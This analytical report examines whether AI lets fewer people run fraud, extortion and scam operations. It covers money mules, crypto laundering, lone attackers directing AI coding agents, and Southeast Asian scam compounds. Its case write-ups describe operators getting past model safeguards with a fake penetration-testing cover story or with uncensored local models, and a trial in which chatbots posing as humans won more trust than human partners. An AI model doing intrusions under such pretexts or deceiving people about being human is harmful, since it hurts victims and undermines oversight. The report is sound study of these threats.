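The British cases also suggest that stolen data is worth much less to someone who can't cash it out at scale. One offender worked mostly alone, selling stolen card and bank details on dark web markets, and relied on relatives for the little cashing out he did. His sales brought in a little over £50,000, although victims lost almost £1 million. Both malware networks with mule groups in Britain involved £2 million or more. Investigators calculated these sums in different ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, one-person operations existed before AI, and they could leave most of the money to others.

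In *Cyber Criminal Networks and Money Mules*, Leukfeldt and Jansen (2015) used records from a major Dutch bank to study 600 completed or attempted frauds between 2011 and 2013, about half phishing and half malware attacks.

| | Phishing (low-tech) | Malware (high-tech) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a single mule | 64% | 98% |
| Attacks with six or more mules | 9% | 0% |
| Attacks for more than €10,000 | 28% | 8% |
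| Mules with a Dutch account | 89% | 38% |

In one incident the offenders used 39 mules to empty a single account, which suggests they were not badly short of mules. Leukfeldt and Jansen suggest that phishing crews took as much as they could from each account because they had to work hard for each victim, often on the phone. Malware worked automatically on many computers, so it made sense to take a smaller sum from each victim and avoid attention.

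If that is right, victims were at least as scarce as mules for many low-tech crews, and the bottleneck argument fits the automated crews better. AI could therefore raise a low-tech crew's output considerably at first by making victims easier to reach. The crew would then become more like the malware crews, which had more access than they could cash out.

The records also give an idea of *k*. In phishing attacks, about three-quarters of the sums that went to individual mules were between €1,000 and €5,000. At €2,500 each, a crew would need 400 transfers to move €1 million. The sample contains 1,005 transfers to 967 mules, so almost every mule appears only once. The same people may have received other stolen money, though, because the sample includes only some of the frauds at one bank.

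Some crews also raised *k* by recruiting bank employees who increased the withdrawal limits on mule accounts, so the crews needed fewer accounts. Trust probably mattered too. Phishing crews sent larger sums to each mule than malware crews did, and Leukfeldt and Jansen think this may be because a local recruiter knew where to find a mule who ran off with the money. A crew could use a chatbot to send recruitment messages to thousands of teenagers, but the crew would not know where to find them, such as at a sports club. Automated recruitment might therefore supply more mules but lead crews to send less money to each.

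Banks also have some control over *k*. Most of the malware attacks used foreign accounts despite the risk that a bank would notice, but some of those transfers may have failed, since the records include attempts. Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues report that losses from banking malware later fell enormously because of measures the banks took.

### Buying accounts and laundering

Mules are still part of online fraud. VU Amsterdam's *How youth become money mules* (2025) calls them a crucial link and describes their accounts as a channel for money from phishing and WhatsApp fraud. In *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms*, a survey of more than 3,000 Dutch people aged 16 to 25, almost ten percent said a recruiter had approached them. That is a large pool of candidates, although the figure does not show how many agreed.

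Counts of the mules that banks and police identify can't show whether the limit has loosened. They rise both when crews recruit more mules and when banks get better at spotting them, and they could fall because offenders have switched to cryptocurrency. The amount of stolen money per mule account would be more informative.

An offender who has no mules can now buy bank accounts instead. Europol's 2026 cybercrime assessment describes small, specialized dark web markets that offer these accounts along with stolen card data and tools for bypassing one-time passwords. Europol's report on criminal networks from the same year finds that crime-as-a-service is becoming more prominent, "particularly for financial services", and that this makes it easier for networks without the necessary expertise to enter.

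A fraudster who buys ten bank accounts no longer needs a recruiter and may be able to run the fraud alone. But unless the accounts are fake or stolen, ten other people opened them, and a supplier had to find those people. If AI lets thousands of beginners collect bank logins, they will compete for the same accounts. The price of accounts should then rise, and much of the gain from AI could go to the launderers.

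Buyers also have to trust the seller, and dark web markets often shut down suddenly with their users' money. In the British business email case, the fraudsters and the mule group kept careful records of transfers, including screenshots that could serve as proof for their partners. The mule group's leader had a conviction and a background in gangs, and investigators saw strong signs that his reputation kept people in line. Software can keep the records, but it can't easily replace the influence of his reputation.

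### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency can remove the need for a mule at the first step, receiving the victim's money. If the victim sends bitcoin directly to the offender, no bank can reverse the payment, and the offender needs no account in the victim's country. This suits ransomware and also investment fraud, where victims believe they are buying an asset. Europol reports that investment fraud involving cryptocurrencies is especially common and that fraudsters can outsource the theft of cryptocurrency to specialists.

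Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues found that cybercriminals liked cash as much as traditional criminals did, and usually changed at least part of their digital money into it. The researchers considered this exchange probably one of the most important bottlenecks, since it tends to leave a trail. Larger exchanges asked customers for identification, so offenders paid a relatively high commission to private exchangers who did not.

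Their evidence is from the 2010s, and criminals have better ways to move money now. Europol describes offshore exchange services, coins that are hard to trace, and services that mix different people's coins to hide where they came from. A few exchangers can handle money for many crews, whereas each mule account carries a few thousand euros. When victims can pay in cryptocurrency, the supply of mules therefore limits crews much less than it did in the Dutch cases, and moving each million takes far fewer people.

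Cryptocurrency does less to reduce the need for mules when the stolen money is in an ordinary bank account. An offender who has broken into the account can try to buy cryptocurrency with the money, but the purchase usually goes through an exchange account in somebody's name. Unless the victim already has an exchange account, the offender needs a mule with one instead of a mule with a bank account.

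### Identities made with AI

AI could ease the limit that mules place on crews by inventing account holders. Crews used false identities before generative AI. A Romanian auction fraud group in the British study opened bank accounts with false documents, and some of the Dutch crews bought fake papers from forgers. Generative AI makes it easy to produce a plausible document and a matching face, and it can animate the face for a video check. A crew that could open accounts this way on demand would not need mules or a forger.

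Even after an AI-made identity passes the bank's identity check, the new account looks suspicious if it receives several thousand euros from a stranger and is emptied within the hour. Banks may also set low limits for new customers, and they can tighten their checks if many invented people apply. AI-made identities therefore raise *M* but may reduce *k*. An account that a real student has used for three years to receive wages and buy groceries is harder to imitate, so recruiters still have a reason to look for students.

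Withdrawing cash from the fake account also requires a real person, who may be filmed at the cash machine. The crew could avoid this by sending the money to a cryptocurrency exchange, but would have to pass another identity check there. If fake identities pass both checks often enough, one offender could take money from an ordinary bank account and turn it into cryptocurrency without recruiting anyone. The offender would probably still have to pay an exchanger to turn the cryptocurrency into cash.

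## Extortion and intrusion campaigns run by one person with AI agents

A one-person crew is more plausible in extortion than in bank fraud because AI agents can now do much of the work of breaking in, and the ransom doesn't have to pass through money mules. Since August 2025, AI companies and security firms have described at least nine campaigns in which one person, or what looked like one person, used AI to attack organizations.

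### GTG-2002

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which an offender labeled GTG-2002 used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. In the ransom notes, the offender demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, although the report says elsewhere that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000.

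The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with a cover story about authorized security testing, the operator's preferred methods and a system for ranking targets. The agent itself then worked inside the victims' networks, doing work that Conti had divided among several roles.

| Role at Conti | What Claude Code did | What was left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Coder and crypter | Wrote tools, disguised them from antivirus software and tried again when a disguise failed | Requesting the tools |
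| Intruder | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems, collected passwords and helped during live intrusions | Setting the methods, apparently supplying some login details, moving on to the next victim |
| Victim researcher | Sorted the stolen records and worked out a ransom from the victim's finances | Accepting or changing the sum |
| Negotiator | Wrote the ransom notes and plans for selling the data if the victim refused | Any actual bargaining |
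| Recruiter and manager | Nothing | Choosing the aim; there was no staff to hire or pay |

The report describes no bargaining and no cash-out, so it is unclear who did either, or whether anyone needed to.

Anthropic concludes that a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire criminal team. The range of tasks and the number of victims support this, but Anthropic names no team for comparison, doesn't estimate how many hours the operator worked, and doesn't explain how it knew that only one person was involved. It banned several accounts, but the number of accounts doesn't establish the number of people, because people can share an account or hold more than one. *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic's AI in Global Extortion Campaign* (Constantinescu, 2025) describes the same offender as a gang. An accomplice who only moved the money would have had no reason to use Claude and would not appear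 in its logs.

Conti had at least 700 victims in about two years, or around 30 a month, so GTG-2002 reached roughly half as many organizations in a month, or slightly more, as Conti and its affiliates did. If all 17 organizations had paid $500,000, the operator would have taken $8.5 million, far more than the $500,000 to $1.8 million per employee that Conti made in the whole of 2021, but if none paid, the operator made nothing. Anthropic reports no payments, so the case can't show that the operator matched a team at making money.

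Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, made a narrower claim in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He said a sophisticated individual can now do what might otherwise have taken a team of sophisticated people. The instruction file fits this account, since somebody had to know enough to write down detailed methods. GTG-2002 is therefore mainly an example of AI saving labor, and it is weak evidence that a beginner could do the same.

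The label "vibe hacking" tends to obscure how skilled an offender is, because an expert can delegate work to AI as freely as a novice can. Like "Vibercrime", the term alludes to programming by chatbot. Anthropic used it in 2025 for coding agents that carry out operations on victims' networks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses it to mean giving the AI a general goal and leaving the details to it, often without understanding the victim's systems.

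### The FortiGate campaign

The offender in a campaign that Amazon discovered in early 2026 seems to have known much less. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a Russian speaker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. These firewalls, which control access to an organization's network, accepted logins from the internet and had weak passwords. The offender then entered the networks behind them and copied complete sets of login credentials from several organizations.

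Some organizations owned more than one of the firewalls, so there were fewer than 600 victims. AWS saw steps that often come before a ransomware attack but reports no ransomware, ransom demand or payment. It suspects a financial motive because the offender attacked indiscriminately.

AWS attributes the campaign to an individual or small group, a size it inferred from the offender's code. The offender had left the code, along with attack plans and victims' data, on a server that anyone could read. There was so much custom software, in several programming languages, that AWS would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. But the code looked AI-generated. For example, it contained comments that merely repeated function names, and it failed in unusual situations. AWS therefore concluded that one person or a very small group had produced all of it.

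This shows that one person could have written the software, but five people with chatbots could have left the same files. Before AI, a large and varied collection of tools was reasonable evidence of a large crew. Investigators can no longer rely on it, and the files contain no other evidence of how many people were involved.

The evidence about skill is better, because the offender's own notes record repeated failures. AWS rates the person's skill as low to medium. They could run standard tools but could not fix a failed attack, and they gave up on well-defended networks and looked for easier ones. AI replaced much of the coding skill the campaign needed but only part of the intrusion skill. This offender probably couldn't have run the campaign without AI, at least not within six weeks, though a competent programmer could have, since guessing passwords on many devices is an old technique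 that is easy to automate.

### JadePuffer

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it considered the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent entered a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and used it to attack a separate database server (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note.

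Clark has several reasons for thinking an agent was in control. The attack consisted of more than 600 distinct pieces of code, full of comments explaining the purpose of each step. People rarely write such comments in code they will use only once. When a login failed, the attacker produced a correct 15-line fix 31 seconds later. The attacker also reacted to ordinary text on the server in a way that required understanding it.

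That is good evidence about who did the technical work. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* attributes the attack to a single hacker, but nothing in Clark's report establishes how many people were behind the agent. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator's password of unknown origin. The operator may have stolen it earlier, bought it or received it from an accomplice.

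The attack was poorly executed as extortion. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the data. The bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in programmers' manuals. Clark considers it possible that the model reproduced the address from its training data, or that the operator controls it. The address has received about 46 bitcoin, but nothing connects that money to the attack.

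Researchers drew different conclusions about skill. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially run the same kind of operation. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who stressed that a person was still directing the model and thought the mistakes were those of an amateur. They could both be right. An amateur with an agent could destroy a company's database, but this one failed to set up the part of the crime that brings in money.

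*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports a second, better-equipped attack within weeks, with the same contact address in the ransom note. This time the agent brought a purpose-built ransomware program that targeted the files of trained AI models and stored its keys in a form the operator could recover. When the agent couldn't download the program, it spent under five and a half minutes writing and revising a series of scripts to get around the problem.

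Clark interprets the new program as an investment by the same operator. The shared address suggests that the operation continued, but a purchase or a new partner could explain the better software equally well. There may also have been fewer victims than the two reports suggest. Clark mentions text planted on the first server, which suggests that the server was a decoy set up by Sysdig. If so, the database server is the only known real victim, because the second attack hit the same decoy.

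### Later campaigns

More cases appeared during 2026, and some were larger. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that a single hacker used Claude Code for about 75 percent of the commands sent to the agencies' computers. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who left major flaws in his own work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* covers a lone extortionist who, according to the security company Sygnia, finished in 72 hours an attack that would otherwise have taken weeks.

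Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story about a Chinese-speaking hacker, covers the campaign that involved the most companies. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes an operator in Taiwan with twelve agents in different roles. The French speaker in the table is a political activist described in Anthropic's 2026 report.

| Lone offender | When | Targets | Known break-ins | Known proceeds |
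|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government hacker | December 2025 to February 2026 | Not known | 9 agencies | Not known |
| French-speaking activist | Spring 2026 | 42 organizations | At least 14 | Not known; political motive |
| Beginner | Reported June 2026 | Not known | 14 companies | Not known |
| Cloud extortionist | Reported July 2026 | 1 company | 1 | Extortion reportedly succeeded; sum not known |
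| Chinese-speaking hacker | From 25 September 2026 | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 companies | Not known |
| BOSSAI operator | Reported November 2026 | Hundreds of organizations | Some universities and emergency services | Not known |

The Chinese-speaking hacker's campaign gives an idea of how much labor agents can supply. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched it through an exposed copy of Cairn, a free platform for running AI agents. The hacker's instructions on tactics were shorter than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland estimated that the campaign cost about $5,000 in model usage, or $50 per successful break-in. Three ordinary Conti employees would have cost slightly more than $5,000 a month.

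A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours, so a hundred took about 2,300 hours, not counting failed attempts. That is more than a year of full-time work for one person, and the hacker's agents did it in roughly three weeks. An hour of an agent's work isn't equal to an hour of a skilled intruder's, so this doesn't mean the hacker replaced a crew of twenty. But no individual could have given that much attention to so many websites in that time.

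Not all of the websites were valuable, so a count of companies can make a campaign look more damaging than it was. The appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that its affected site held only product support information, and the farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took overall.

BOSSAI illustrates why more agents do not always produce more output. Commercial models helped the operator build infrastructure, but they and Chinese open models repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or attack. The operator switched to models with their refusals removed and ran them locally, where they had less computing power and worked less well. Acronis found that the agents made many mistakes and at times produced more material than one person could handle. Because they were instructed not to bother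 the operator, they also made poor decisions alone, such as skipping a Honduran military base that they classified as outside their assignment.

Someone has to read what the agents find and decide what it is worth. In the cases Anthropic describes in its 2026 report, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. If an offender runs enough agents, reviewing their output could become a job for a second person. Better models should reduce this work by making fewer mistakes and ranking their own findings, so the need for review may not limit lone offenders for long.

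Established groups have adopted agents too. Aurora, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, used the coding tool Cursor, running a Claude model, against ten victims in April and May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* notes that the agent did not always do what the gang wanted. OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* compares the activity in the logs to a junior intruder working with a senior engineer on call. This suggests that agents can substitute for skill within a gang, which could let it hire cheaper intruders without reducing their number.

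Anthropic's 2026 report also covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The affiliates had their own tools and methods, but Anthropic considers them part of the same overall operation. They apparently still saw some benefit in belonging to a collective, perhaps because victims already fear its name.

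### Bought tools, stolen access and missing payments

Even if each of these offenders worked alone, other people supplied some of what they used. Most of the tools were free. Developers of free security software don't knowingly serve offenders, so they don't belong in any of the three headcounts. Cairn's developer, for example, said the platform was not designed for attacks.

Getting access to AI is more likely to involve other criminals. Anthropic describes a market in which brokers resell stolen keys that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. A lone offender who buys such a key adds the thief and the broker to the supply chain. The French-speaking activist needed no broker because they wrote a program that searched public sources for exposed keys, and they ran the campaign on those keys for a month.

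Whether anyone paid is even harder to establish. Of the lone operators described here, only the cloud extortionist is reported to have succeeded. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* states that the attacker did "successfully extort the victim" but gives no sum. Anthropic's 2026 report gives few specific amounts. In one case, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into, through programs that reward people for reporting security flaws.

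Victims often keep payments secret, so the lack of reported payments doesn't mean there were none. But it leaves little evidence about how well a lone extortionist can collect payment, the half of the operation for which groups like Conti had negotiators and a reputation. An extortionist nobody has heard of must convince the victim that the stolen data is real and that paying will stop its publication. AI can help with the first of these. FulcrumSec, an extortion group that claims to have broken into 25 organizations, uses AI to analyze stolen data and put more pressure on victims in negotiations, though it doesn't need AI to break in, according to Lawfare. AI helps much less with the second, because a well-written message is weak evidence that the sender will keep a promise.

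### One-person operations before AI

Before generative AI, capable people were already breaking into many organizations alone or nearly alone. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, wrote a program to find badly configured cloud accounts and used it to take data from more than 30 organizations, including records of over 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019. A jury convicted her in 2022. She broke into more organizations than GTG-2002 is known to have, but she did not run an extortion campaign against them.

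A hacker who called himself Fxmsp sold access to company networks. The security company Group-IB reported in 2020 that he had offered access to 135 companies in 44 countries over about three years and had earned at least $1.5 million, with one known partner who handled sales. He did not negotiate ransoms, because the criminals who bought the access carried out the rest of each attack.

Attacks on databases also had a precedent. Clark compares JadePuffer's ransom note with those of older campaigns that deleted databases and demanded money. Some of those campaigns used the same contact address for thousands of victims. Simple scripts were enough to run them. An agent that attacks one database and loses the key gives its operator little or no advantage over such a script, even if the software is impressive.

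The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of what AI adds. Thompson's program looked for the same mistake everywhere and the old database scripts repeated one trick, but agents can adapt to each victim. In one case Fagerland watched, agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and spent hours working out how to get into one. Before AI, an expert could do this for a few victims at a time, and a script could not do it at all. If AI lets one person do it for a hundred victims, it saves even an expert labor.

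A skilled individual could probably have carried out each step of the GTG-2002 campaign without AI, but not against 17 organizations in a month, unless the intrusions were much simpler than Anthropic implies. The French-speaking activist also built a search engine to find people from a political movement in tens of millions of rows of stolen data, which might have taken a good programmer months without AI.

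### Bias in company reports

Almost everything known about these campaigns comes from companies that can benefit commercially from reporting them. An AI company that describes its model doing the work of a criminal team also advertises how capable the model is. A security company that discovers a new kind of attack can sell protection against it, and gets more attention if the attack is the first of its kind. Brandefense (2026) notes that the account of JadePuffer relies on a single vendor's research, and that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it.

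Secondhand accounts make the problem worse. Axios reported that JadePuffer's agents negotiated with the victim, but Clark's report describes only a ransom note with a contact address.

The companies' best defense is that only the AI company has the full record of what the offender asked and what the model did. Victims see what happened on their own networks, and police may eventually seize a computer. The reports also contain much that is inconvenient for their publishers. Anthropic admits that criminals used its product against hospitals, and AWS presents its offender as rather incompetent.

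Outsiders have checked some of the claims. Reuters identified the Chinese-speaking hacker's victims from the agents' activity, and several companies acknowledged incidents. In the Mexican case, the security company Gambit discovered the hack, and Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts, according to Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Such checks mostly confirm that the break-ins happened and that the offender used AI, but seldom confirm the number of offenders.

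The way investigators find cases creates another bias. Amazon, NorForge and Gambit all found offenders who had left their own systems open to the internet. More careful offenders might never appear in a report, so careless ones are overrepresented, and the many mistakes in these cases don't show that lone offenders with AI are usually incompetent. AI companies can monitor only their own models, so they lose sight of anyone who switches to a model running on a private computer.

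Anthropic warns that its 2026 cases are notable and new, not typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques used, so this sample isn't random either. While 69 percent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most offenders apparently used AI to do part of a coder's job, not to replace a crew.

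Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the offender, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, so it explains about 8 percent of the variation. Less skilled offenders can thus rank high if they let the model work inside a victim's network. Because the study counts accounts, it can't show whether a high-risk account belonged to a person working alone or to a member of a gang.

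## Scam call centres and compounds: work that chatbots could take over

Fraud that depends on long conversations employs far more people than computer intrusion does, and most of them spend their shifts talking or writing to victims. Chatbots can do much of this work, so AI could replace more people here than in any other kind of crew. But the operations that police and researchers described up to late 2026 still employed large numbers of people to do it.

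### The Albanian call centres

On 17 April 2026, police searched three call centres in Tirana that sold fake investments to people in several European countries. Eurojust (2026), the EU agency that coordinates cross-border prosecutions, puts the victims' losses at more than €50 million. According to Fixed Intel, a security news site, the business employed up to 450 people, with departments for finding customers, keeping them, finance, IT and human resources.

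Operators worked in teams of six to eight, each covering one language, such as German, Italian or Greek. Every team had a leader, and every call centre had a manager above the team leaders. Operators earned about €800 a month plus a commission for each successful scam. They also called people who had already lost money and offered to recover it for a first deposit of €500.

Dividing €50 million by 450 people gives about €111,000 per employee over the life of the scheme. This figure may be too low, because the losses are a minimum and the staff number is a maximum. But staff turnover would reduce it. If 900 people had passed through the 450 jobs, each would have brought in half as much. The €111,000 is far below Conti's $500,000 to $1.8 million per employee in a single year.

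Labor also took a much larger share of the proceeds than at Conti. Austrian authorities began investigating after many victims came forward in Vienna around June 2023, 34 months before the raid. If the call centres were fully staffed for those 34 months and everyone earned the basic €800, wages came to about €12 million, a quarter of the known losses. Conti's known payroll was about 5 percent of the core group's estimated share. Call centre owners therefore have a stronger financial reason to replace staff with software.

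Police arrested ten of the 450 employees, about 2 percent, so arrests would be a very poor guide to the size of this crew. They also seized 443 computers and six laptops, almost exactly one per employee, so the equipment is a better guide.

Replacing operators with AI would cut supervisors' jobs too, as at Conti. If 360 of the 450 employees were operators, they needed 45 to 60 team leaders. Software that speaks every language would also remove the need to hire by language. But neither Eurojust nor Fixed Intel mentions AI, and the business kept a large staff for almost three years while chatbots improved enormously.

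### How many people work in scam compounds

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are much larger. They are guarded sites with offices and dormitories, and the biggest hold tens of thousands of workers. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), puts the total workforce at 300,000 or more people from 66 countries.

Nobody has counted these people, and OHCHR relies on other organizations' estimates, including those in *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), a report by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). USIP estimates that there are 120,000 scammers in Myanmar, 100,000 in Cambodia and 85,000 in Laos, out of 500,000 worldwide. The figures for the three countries add up to 305,000, which may be where the UN's number comes from.

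The figures for Myanmar and Cambodia are older still. UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* gives the same two numbers, from the UN's 2023 report, as estimates of people whom criminals may be forcing to run scams, while USIP uses them for all scammers. The 2026 estimate is therefore probably based in part on numbers from 2023, so comparing it with the 2023 figures can't show whether AI has reduced the workforce.

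Revenue estimates don't help either. USIP assumed that every scammer brings in $350 a day and multiplied this by the headcount to get $63.9 billion a year. Dividing that total by the headcount gives about $128,000 per person per year, which is the same assumption in annual form. OHCHR cites $64 billion as the industry's annual profits, while UN News (2026) calls it revenue.

The share of workers who are there against their will is also unknown. OHCHR writes that criminals deceived the majority about the work or the conditions, and it regards people recruited this way as trafficking victims, but it gives no percentage. Official decisions about who was trafficked are of little use, because authorities often fail to screen the people they release. Of 6,364 people removed from one economic zone in Laos between September 2022 and December 2024, the authorities formally recognized only 25 as trafficking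 victims, or 0.4 percent.

Consent at the start is a poor way to separate crew members from victims. Some people knew they would be running scams and went because they needed the money, but then could not leave and suffered the same violence as the others. If a crew means people who knowingly work together, a prisoner who types messages under threat of torture hardly belongs to it. A compound with 300 workers may therefore have a crew of a few dozen, and the rest are victims whose labor the crew exploits.

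### Who does what

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how these operations divide their work. It covers romance-baiting, also called "pig butchering", in which a scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in higher positions, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through aid organizations, survivor networks and their own contacts, and accepted only people who were physically safe. The sample therefore leans towards workers who got out, and provides less evidence about those who stayed by choice.

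Insiders described three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the first, workers send many opening messages and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. In the second, they write to the remaining targets every day until they gain their trust. In the third, senior staff take over the conversation and persuade the victim to invest. Low-level workers often never learn how the company takes the money.

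In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13 percent handled the final stage, management, technology and money laundering. The researchers worked this out from insiders' accounts, floor plans that survivors drew and staffing data that human resources employees confirmed. The paper's abstract applies the 87 percent to scam labor in general, but a single division is not enough evidence for that. Still, the figure is close to the share of chatters in the hypothetical 100-person operation used earlier.

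In that division, about 261 people did work that is mostly scripted text, and 39 did everything else. If chatbots took over all the scripted work and the volume of work stayed the same, the division could shrink to 39 people. The compound would also need fewer guards, cooks and recruiters, who may not be among the 300.

All 145 insiders said that senior specialists run the final stage, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep running this stage, since it requires improvising when a victim resists. That is a reasonable forecast for the near future, but the bosses' caution shows only what they are willing to delegate, and nobody has tested whether current models could do this work.

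### Assisting a chatter and replacing one

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked more questions about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said workers used ChatGPT every day. In most of these uses, a person still handled every message.

| Use of AI | How common | What the worker still does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating, polishing and drafting messages | Routine | Pastes in the conversation, then copies out the reply | Skill substitution, some labor saving |
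| Changing a face in video calls | Routine | Appears on the call | Skill substitution |
| Sending the first greeting | Emerging | Takes over when somebody replies | Replaces part of the first stage |
| Drafting replies to several victims at once | Emerging | Handles more conversations | Labor saving |
| Running the whole relationship | No reports | Nothing until the handover | Would replace most chatters |

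"Routine" means that at least 75 percent of the 34 insiders reported the practice, and "emerging" means fewer than 35 percent.

The clearest effect was on language. One worker reported speaking no English and leaving all of it to ChatGPT, which could also adjust the emotional tone. This widens the pool of people whom traffickers can profitably exploit, because workers only need to be able to copy and paste.

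AI had begun to replace workers only for the opening messages. Ling Li, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune that AI writes and sends these in some centres (Ang (2025), in *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes*), but because of her role in the study, this is not independent confirmation. Opening messages are the easiest part to automate, because most recipients never reply. Workers spend most of their hours on the second stage, which can last for months, and the researchers received no reports of a company that had automated it completely.

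Some companies had added jobs because of AI. Insiders mentioned software teams, AI specialists and staff who produced fake photographs to match what workers had told victims. So far, AI has replaced few chatters. If it replaced many, these new jobs would offset little of the loss, because a few specialists can serve hundreds of chatters.

### A trial of AI against human chat partners

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment to test whether a model could do the second stage alone. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would each chat with two people, but one of the two was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

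Of 36 volunteers, four took part in a pilot and ten dropped out, which left 22. They came from 12 countries and were recruited mostly through one university's community and networks. For seven days they texted both partners on WhatsApp and were supposed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. Both partners followed a plan based on real scam playbooks, without the romance. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

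| Result | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who installed the app | 46% | 18% |
| Share of volunteers' messages received | 70–80% | 20–30% |
| Overall trust | Higher (p = 0.007) | Lower |
| Emotional trust | Higher (p = 0.004) | Lower |
| Reliability | No clear difference (p = 0.076) | No clear difference |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if volunteers trusted both partners equally. The trust results are fairly strong for such a small group. Volunteers described the AI partner as a good listener, and one called the conversations "almost addictive". When the AI forgot a name or introduced itself twice, volunteers accepted a simple excuse.

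The compliance result is weaker than it looks, because in a group of 22 the percentages amount to about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but whether it is depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a standard exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, it gives 0.18, which is only weak evidence of a difference.

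The two partners also recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the AI suggested a productivity app that its invented character had supposedly helped improve and had mentioned two days earlier. Some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. The researchers do not list this difference among the study's limits.

They acknowledge that a week is short, that they required people to keep chatting, and that installing a free app is a much smaller risk than investing savings. Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team. This gave them a university's backing, an advantage scammers lack, so the trial shows little about how well AI would do with a stranger who has no reason to answer.

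The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice and may face punishment if they fail, so the AI beat a fairly weak opponent. But a company only needs software that is good enough and costs less than its workers. In this trial, models from early 2025 kept up a believable friendship for a week, and today's models are considerably better.

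Once the volunteers learned that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight. The result also suggests that the conversations contained clues, and that people who expect chatbots could detect some of them.

Built-in safeguards would have done little to stop a company from automating. When the researchers instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human character, none disclosed in any test that it was an AI. The researchers also ran three content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations. One filter flagged 18.8 percent and the others 2 percent or less, always for harmless remarks unrelated to the scam. Most of the conversation in such a fraud is friendly, so a filter that checks single messages has little to detect.

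### Why coerced labor slows automation

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than using a model. The paper gives no prices. Models have become much cheaper since those interviews, but coerced labour costs so little that it may still be cheaper.

None of the 19 survivors OHCHR interviewed had received the full promised salary. Many described shifts of more than 16 hours, so one person did the work of two ordinary employees. Companies also fined workers for missed targets or invented charges. One survivor had to pay more than $3,000 for his release, and captors demanded $30,000 for another. A company that replaced its prisoners with software would lose the income from fines and release payments.

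AI could replace chatters, but it can also make it easier to traffic new ones. OHCHR reports that criminals use it to search social media for people in financial trouble and to write convincing job offers in those people's languages.

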